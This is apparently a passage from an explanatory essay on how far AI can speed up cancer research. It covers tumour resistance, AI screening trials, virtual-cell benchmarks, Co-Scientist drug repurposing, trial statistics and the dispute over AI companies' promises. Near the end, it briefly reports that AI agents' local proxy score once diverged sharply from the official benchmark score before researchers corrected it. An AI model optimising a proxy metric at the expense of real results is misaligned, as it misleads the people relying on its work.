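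That is a strong argument, and it means the table could be far too pessimistic. But the slow part was making stronger magnets, not thinking of using them. SPARC's magnets use a class of superconductors that physicists discovered in 1986, and manufacturers took decades to learn to make long, reliable tapes of them. Smaller machines also make the materials problem worse. If a reactor produces the same power with half the wall area, twice as many neutrons hit each square metre, and the wall wears out in about half the time.

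## Cancer

Fusion researchers can fire a shot, count the neutrons and change the settings the same day, whereas cancer researchers need years to find out whether a drug lengthens patients' lives, even though they can see within days what it does to cells in a dish. Nobody has equations that predict how a tumour will respond to treatment, and the treatment itself changes the tumour.

### Many diseases that evolve

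A cancer begins when a cell acquires changes in its DNA that let it multiply when it should not. These changes differ between cancers. One lung tumour may depend on a faulty version of the gene KRAS and another on a faulty EGFR, and a drug that targets one fault does little against a tumour that depends on the other. The word "cancer" covers over 200 diseases, according to *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon*, an article on the AI news site Transformer. Even the cells of a single tumour differ, because they keep mutating as they divide.

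These mutations are why drugs stop working. A tumour one centimetre across contains about a billion cells. Suppose a mutation that protects a cell from a drug arises once in ten million divisions. By the time the tumour reaches that size, the mutation will have arisen about 100 times, and counting descendants there may be 2,000 resistant cells. The drug kills all the others. If the survivors double every month, the tumour is back to its old size in about 19 months, and the drug no longer affects it.

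Giving two drugs at once helps a great deal. If resistance to each drug requires a different mutation, fewer than one in a thousand tumours of this size will contain a cell that resists both. Drug combinations now cure most children with acute lymphoblastic leukaemia. But a patient with widespread cancer may have a trillion tumour cells, and at least one of them is then quite likely to resist both drugs. Some mutations also protect cells against several drugs, some cells survive by going dormant, and every added drug brings side effects.

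Biologists have known since 1982 that faulty KRAS drives many tumours, but the first approved drug against it, sotorasib, came only in 2021. In a trial of 345 people with lung cancer, the disease got worse after a median of 5.6 months on sotorasib, compared with 4.5 months on chemotherapy, and patients on sotorasib did not live longer. *AI Is Not Enough*, an essay on drug discovery, argues that models trained on fixed data sets miss how tumours adapt to treatment.

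### What solving it could mean

Few people would die of cancer if doctors could prevent it, cure it or control it for decades, and they can already do each of these for some cancers. In England, women who were offered the human papillomavirus vaccine at 12 or 13 have had 87 per cent less cervical cancer than earlier generations. Most people with chronic myeloid leukaemia take a daily pill and live about as long as anyone else. Chemotherapy usually cures testicular cancer even after it has spread.

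Epidemiologists have a looser definition of a cure. Demsas (2026) explains in *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?* that they call a cancer cured if, after five years, the survivors are statistically indistinguishable from everyone else. She is cautiously optimistic about AI because it is good at recognising patterns, which could help doctors find tumours early. Nearly everyone with breast cancer that has not spread survives five years, compared with about a third of those whose cancer has spread to distant organs.

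That comparison exaggerates the benefit of early detection. If a tumour will kill a woman at 70 whatever her doctors do, finding it when she is 63 instead of 68 makes her a five-year survivor without lengthening her life. A randomised trial is a better test. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, called MASAI, AI helped radiologists read the mammograms of half of them. Demsas cites its finding that 12 per cent fewer cancers appeared between screenings in the AI group, but the difference, 82 cancers against 93, could easily be due to chance. The trial did show that the AI-supported readings were no worse and took radiologists much less work.

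### Finding a target

Treating cancers that doctors cannot prevent or catch early requires finding a weakness that a treatment can exploit. C2S-Scale, a language model with 27 billion parameters from Google and Yale, is a good example of AI doing this. It reads each cell as text, in the form of a list of the cell's gene names in order of activity (Rizvi, Levine and colleagues, 2025, *Scaling Large Language Models For Next-Generation Single-Cell Analysis*).

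Many tumours escape the immune system because their cells display too few protein fragments on their surface for immune cells to recognise. *How a Gemma model helped discover a new potential cancer therapy pathway* (Azizi and Perozzi, 2025) describes a search for a drug that would make cells display more of these fragments, but only where a little interferon, an immune signal, was already present. The researchers had a Gemma model simulate the effects of more than 4,000 drugs on patient samples with some interferon and on isolated cells without any. Between 10 and 30 per cent of the drugs it picked out already had a known link to the effect.

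One of the others was silmitasertib, which blocks an enzyme called CK2. The researchers tested it on human neuroendocrine cells, a type absent from the model's training data. Silmitasertib alone had no effect on the display, low-dose interferon alone had a modest effect, and the two together increased it by about 50 per cent.

This is a success, because the model predicted an unusual pattern that then appeared in an unfamiliar kind of cell. But Azizi and Perozzi report a laboratory test of only one drug, too few to estimate how often the model is right. The experiment also measured a marker on cells in a dish, and in a patient, immune cells would still have to find and kill the tumour. Silmitasertib had been in cancer trials for years, so other people had already designed it and tested its safety.

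### Virtual cells

A "virtual cell" is a model that could predict any cell's response to any change. With a reliable one, biologists could run C2S-Scale's kind of search for every cancer and trust the answers. In 2025, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found that none of seven deep-learning models beat simple baselines at predicting the effects of altering genes, which suggested that a reliable virtual cell was a long way off.

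Other groups found much the same. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025), from Pfizer, presented a simple method that beat the best deep-learning models. *Systema* compared three established models with plain averages on ten data sets. One of these baselines predicts the effect of altering two genes together by averaging the effects of altering each one separately, and it did about as well as the models.

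Earlier tests had made the models look better than they were. If a cell has 20,000 active genes and an experiment changes 100 of them, a model that predicts no change at all is correct for 99.5 per cent of them. *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* found that many models were accurate by this kind of measure but often missed the changes that the experiments caused. The models score better on some newer tests, and a review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, says that "the jury is still out".

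The results of the 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge are somewhat more encouraging. Entrants had to predict how human cell lines would respond when researchers turned down each of 300 genes. They got untreated cells from each line but no examples of its responses. A score of 0 means doing no better than predicting the average response every time, and a score of 1 means doing as well as a repeat of the real experiment. The median team scored 0.071.

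*Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition entry that AI agents built over 34 days, with a researcher sending them a few short messages a day. The agents ran 4,550 experiments on a computer, and the campaign cost about $7,700. The entry's score rose from 0.104 to 0.234. It scored 0.220 on three further cell lines that the organisers had kept back for a single final test, placing 102nd out of 807.

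A general system of agents can now build a model that predicts responses in unfamiliar cells better than guessing the average does, for less than many laboratories spend on one experiment. That is better than one would have expected from the 2025 results. But the model's score of 0.22 is much closer to the score for guessing the average than to the score for repeating the experiment, and the cells were in a dish, not in a body. The agents also needed laboratory data. They started with 14 million cells from published experiments and raised their score partly by finding more data.

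### Designing a treatment

The quickest way to get a new cancer treatment is to find another use for an existing drug, since doctors already know its side effects. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) used Google's Co-Scientist to look for such uses. They gave it a list of 2,300 approved drugs and 34 types of cancer, and its agents ranked possible uses in a tournament. Oncologists then chose five drugs to test from the 30 top candidates for acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer.

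Three of the five drugs slowed the growth of leukaemia cells. The most potent was binimetinib, a melanoma drug that worked at concentrations as low as 2 nanomolar in three of the four leukaemia cell lines, but only at much higher concentrations in non-leukaemic cells. However, in an earlier trial, binimetinib did little on its own for patients whose leukaemia had resisted treatment. Another of the three was cerivastatin, a cholesterol drug that its maker withdrew in 2001 after patients died of muscle breakdown.

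The researchers then asked for drugs with no previous laboratory evidence of working against this leukaemia. Experts picked three from the resulting list, and one, KIRA6, worked. The table shows how much KIRA6 it took to halve the growth of each cell line.

| Cell line | KIRA6 needed (nanomolar) |
|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 |
| TK6 (not leukaemia) | 180 |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 |
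| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold gap in sensitivity to KIRA6 between KG-1a and the non-leukaemic cells. But two of the four leukaemia lines are harder to kill than the non-leukaemic cells, so a dose that worked on them would probably do more harm than good. Sensitivity varies by a factor of 175 across the four lines, even though they all have the same diagnosis. KIRA6 is also a laboratory compound, not an approved medicine, so it has no record of safe use in patients.

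Co-Scientist may be more useful for finding drug combinations, which are the best-known defence against resistance. The 2,300 drugs make about 2.6 million pairs and two billion triples, far too many to test. Co-Scientist proposed seven combinations, and in MOLM-13 cells the drugs in most of them worked better together than separately. In KG-1a cells the results were mixed, and some of the drugs interfered with one another.

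Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) describes such hypotheses as "largely straightforward", each proposing that a particular drug will work for a particular disease. That is fair, but matching an old drug to the right disease could still save lives. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that their system reads mainly open-access papers, which rarely report failed experiments. They also call the laboratory tests a first check that cannot replace animal studies and trials.

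### AI-designed drugs in trials

Companies have also used AI and molecular simulation to design new cancer drugs, and some have reached patients. Exscientia stopped developing one, EXS-21546, in 2023 because it would have been hard to find a dose that was both effective and safe. In August 2025 Schrödinger abandoned SGR-2921, a drug for the same leukaemia that Co-Scientist worked on, after linking two deaths to the treatment.

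Relay Therapeutics has done better with zovegalisib, a breast cancer drug that came partly from long simulations of how its target protein moves. In an early trial, patients who took it with a hormone treatment went a median of about ten months before their disease got worse. In 2025 the company began a large trial comparing it with an existing drug.

A new drug normally goes through three phases of trials. Phase I mainly tests safety and dose, phase II tests for signs that the drug works, and phase III usually compares it with standard treatment. In 2024 Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted how many AI-discovered drugs for all diseases had succeeded in phases I and II. The table compares their figures with the success rates an industry group reported for cancer drugs from 2011 to 2020.

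| Stage | All cancer drugs | AI-discovered drugs, all diseases |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 49% | 21 of 24 (88%) |
| Phase II | 25% | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Phase III | 48% | too few to count |
| Approval after phase III | 92% | none yet |

Multiplying the success rates in the cancer column gives a drug entering phase I about a 5 per cent chance of approval. If AI raised the phase I rate to 88 per cent and changed nothing else, the chance would be about 9 per cent. That would be valuable, but more than nine in ten drugs would still fail. The phase II figure would matter more if it held up, but it is based on only ten drugs, so the true rate could be anywhere from 12 to 74 per cent. Part of the phase I advantage may come from companies choosing well-understood targets. Transformer notes that no drug labelled as AI-discovered has reached the market.

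Moderna and Merck take a different approach to the variety of cancers, by making a vaccine for each patient. They sequence the patient's tumour, and an algorithm chooses up to 34 of its mutations for the immune system to attack. In a trial of 157 people who had had surgery for melanoma, adding the vaccine to an existing drug roughly halved the risk of recurrence or death over three years. The vaccine shows how an algorithm can help tailor a treatment to one person's tumour, but Transformer rightly calls enthusiasts' claim that it was discovered with AI a huge stretch. The algorithm was ordinary machine learning, and the vaccine was in patients years before ChatGPT existed.

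### Choosing patients

The KIRA6 results show why it matters who gets a drug. Suppose a drug halves the death rate in 30 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest. The death rate among all patients then falls by about 15 per cent. By the formula in the next part, a trial in all patients would need about 1,600 deaths to detect that reliably, compared with 88 in a trial restricted to the patients who benefit. Identifying those patients in advance would save years, and might allow a drug to succeed that would otherwise fail.

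Some of AI's best results are in cancer. In 2023 Daniel Spratt and colleagues trained a model on biopsy images and medical records to predict which men with prostate cancer benefit from adding hormone treatment to radiotherapy. They tested it on 1,594 men from a trial that had begun in the 1990s. The model predicted that about a third of them would benefit. In that group, hormone treatment cut the risk of the cancer spreading by about two-thirds, and in the others it made no clear difference. The researchers didn't have to wait for results because others had already followed the men for 15 years.

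Co-Scientist's attempt was less convincing. It first suggested giving binimetinib to newly diagnosed patients, because the drug had worked poorly in people whose leukaemia had resisted many treatments. When Gottweis and colleagues asked for a more detailed clinical analysis, it recommended the drug for frail, heavily treated patients, on the grounds that binimetinib would not interact badly with their antifungal medicines. That is useful safety information, but these patients are quite similar to those the drug had already done little to help.

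### Counting deaths

However an AI finds a drug, someone has to show that it helps. Suppose the drug really cuts the death rate by 25 per cent, which statisticians write as a hazard ratio (HR) of 0.75. Half the patients get the drug and the other half get standard treatment. The number of deaths that the trial must observe is:

deaths = 4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln HR)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 1.28 gives the trial a 90 per cent chance of detecting the benefit, known as its power. With n deaths, the uncertainty in the logarithm of the measured hazard ratio is about 2/√n. The logarithm of 0.75 is −0.288, and 0.288 has to be 3.24 (1.96 + 1.28) times the uncertainty, so the trial needs 508 deaths.

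Suppose 800 patients join at a steady rate over two years, and median survival on standard treatment is 18 months. If death rates stay constant, the 508th death comes about 43 months after the first patient joins. For an early-stage cancer with a median survival of ten years, a trial of 2,000 patients who join over three years would take more than six years. These times exclude the earlier phases, which usually take years.

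Enrolling more patients would shorten the trials. If 1,600 people joined the first trial in the same two years, it would reach its 508 deaths after about 24 months. But only about 22,000 Americans a year are diagnosed with acute myeloid leukaemia, and roughly 7 per cent of American cancer patients join a treatment trial, which is enough for about two trials that each enrol 800 people a year. Genewein and colleagues expect hypothesis tournaments like Co-Scientist's to become cheap enough for almost anyone to run. If they do, there will be plenty of candidate treatments for those two trials.

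### Ways round the wait

A better drug shortens a trial more than any other change. The table is based on the first trial above, with patients joining at the same pace.

| Cut in the death rate | Deaths needed | Months until then |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 508 | 43 |
| 40% | 162 | 20 |
| 50% | 88 | 15 |
| 75% | 22 | 8 |

A drug that works much better is quicker to prove, although Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist who writes about drug development, points out in Transformer that improving the odds that a drug works does not speed up the proof. The first patient took imatinib, a daily pill for chronic myeloid leukaemia, in June 1998. At adequate doses, blood counts returned to normal in 53 of the first 54 patients with early-phase disease, an effect large enough to see without sophisticated statistics. American regulators approved the drug in May 2001. If AI could find drugs that good for other cancers,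 most of the waiting would disappear.

Imatinib works so well against chronic myeloid leukaemia because a single faulty protein drives the disease. Most of the common cancers have several drivers, so a superhuman designer would probably have to find combinations of drugs to treat them.

Another way is to measure something that happens sooner than death. Regulators approved the papillomavirus vaccine in 2006 because it prevented precancerous lesions, and the fall in cervical cancer confirmed their judgment about 15 years later. But early measures can also mislead. In a trial for multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, adding the drug venetoclax almost doubled the time before the disease got worse, from 11.5 to 22.4 months. Yet at an early analysis, 21 per cent of the patients given venetoclax had died, compared with 11 per cent of the others.

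An AI that designs drugs to improve a marker may find drugs that improve the marker without helping patients. Wang and colleagues had a mild form of this problem. Their agents could submit only two entries a day for official scoring, so they built a local score to guide the search, and one early entry gained six times as much locally as officially. They corrected the local score whenever the two scores diverged, and its correlation with the official score rose from 0.24 to about 0.8. Doctors can make a marker more reliable in the same way, but each comparison requires a completed trial, which takes much longer than a day.

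Adaptive trials can change as results come in, dropping a treatment that is failing or sending more patients to one that is working. They can also test several drugs against a shared control group. Five separate trials, each with 400 people on a drug and 400 controls, need 4,000 patients, while five drug groups of 400 sharing one control group of 400 need 2,400. This makes better use of scarce patients, but researchers testing a moderately good drug still have to wait for enough deaths to measure its effect.

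Simulated patients could replace the control group altogether. If a computer knew exactly how long patients would have lived on standard treatment, everyone in the trial could get the new drug, and 127 deaths would be enough. In the example, these would take about 18 months instead of 43. But if the simulation overstated the death rate on standard treatment by a third, a worthless drug would appear to cut deaths by 25 per cent. A safer method keeps a real control group and uses predictions of each patient's outcome only to reduce random variation. European regulators accepted a version of this method in 2022 for some trials, though not for ones that measure survival.

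None of this simulates what the new drug will do. That would take something like a virtual cell for every tissue in the body and a model of how the tumour evolves.

### The dispute over promised cures

Leaders of AI companies have been promising cancer cures for years, with varying degrees of caution. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in 2025 that AI with ten gigawatts of computing could perhaps work out how to cure cancer. His colleague Greg Brockman shared the story of a man who used ChatGPT to help get a personalised vaccine made for his dog. Demsas notes that ChatGPT helped the owner find the right people and techniques, but did not make the vaccine or cure the dog.

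Fortune's *The U.S. just bet $1 billion...* (2025) reports that the American government hopes two new supercomputers will help make most cancers manageable. Trey Ideker, a biologist at the University of California, San Diego, told the magazine that cancer research is "more data-limited" and that collecting patient data deserves as much money as computing.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has since conceded that most people find talk of AI curing cancer deceptive, and that AI companies have not yet delivered on their big promises. Transformer reports that he thinks the answer is "actually curing cancer". He also wants regulators to prepare for treatments that unexpectedly work very well.

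The fullest criticism is the essay *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* (2026), by Emilia Javorsky, a physician who directs a programme at the Future of Life Institute. The institute has called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, so she, like the AI companies, is not neutral. She argues that the companies are using cancer to sell superintelligence and that a lack of intelligence is not what limits medicine. She cites an estimate that the doubling time of medical knowledge fell from 50 years in the 1950s to 73 days by 2020, without a matching fall in deaths. Five-year survival for oesophageal cancer, which killed her father, has risen only from about 20 to 21.9 per cent in 14 years.

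Javorsky compares the National Cancer Institute's $7.2 billion budget with the $540 billion she expects private investors to spend on building superintelligence in 2026. In the essay's summary, she lists other obstacles, including medical records that hospitals designed for billing, biomedical findings that other laboratories cannot reproduce, and a market that pays more for long treatment than for a cure. She wants money to go to narrower AI tools, better data and adaptive trials.

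Some of her evidence is weak. The number of papers is a poor measure of intelligence, since many unreliable papers can make a field harder to understand. She is also wrong that cancer mortality and drug approvals are largely flat. The American death rate from cancer fell by about a third between 1991 and 2022 because of less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment. American regulators now approve roughly twice as many new drugs a year as they did in the 2000s.

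The best reply to her is also in her own plan. She calls the validation of early markers the "highest-leverage technical problem in medicine", and a brilliant researcher could make a lot of progress on it. Transformer describes a circular problem, because AI could validate markers that would speed up trials, but the data would have to come from trials at today's pace. Spratt's prostate model shows a partial solution, since decades of finished trials have left tissue samples and known outcomes in storage. A machine could learn from all of them without repeating those trials, but it would still have to wait for results from patients on new kinds of treatment.

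Intelligence can therefore do more about data and time than Javorsky allows, especially if it finds treatments with very large effects. It has less influence over the other obstacles she describes. Hepatitis C, a virus that causes liver cancer, shows how much those obstacles matter. Modern drugs cure about 95 per cent of the people who take them, but according to sources Demsas cites, two-thirds of patients do not get proper treatment.
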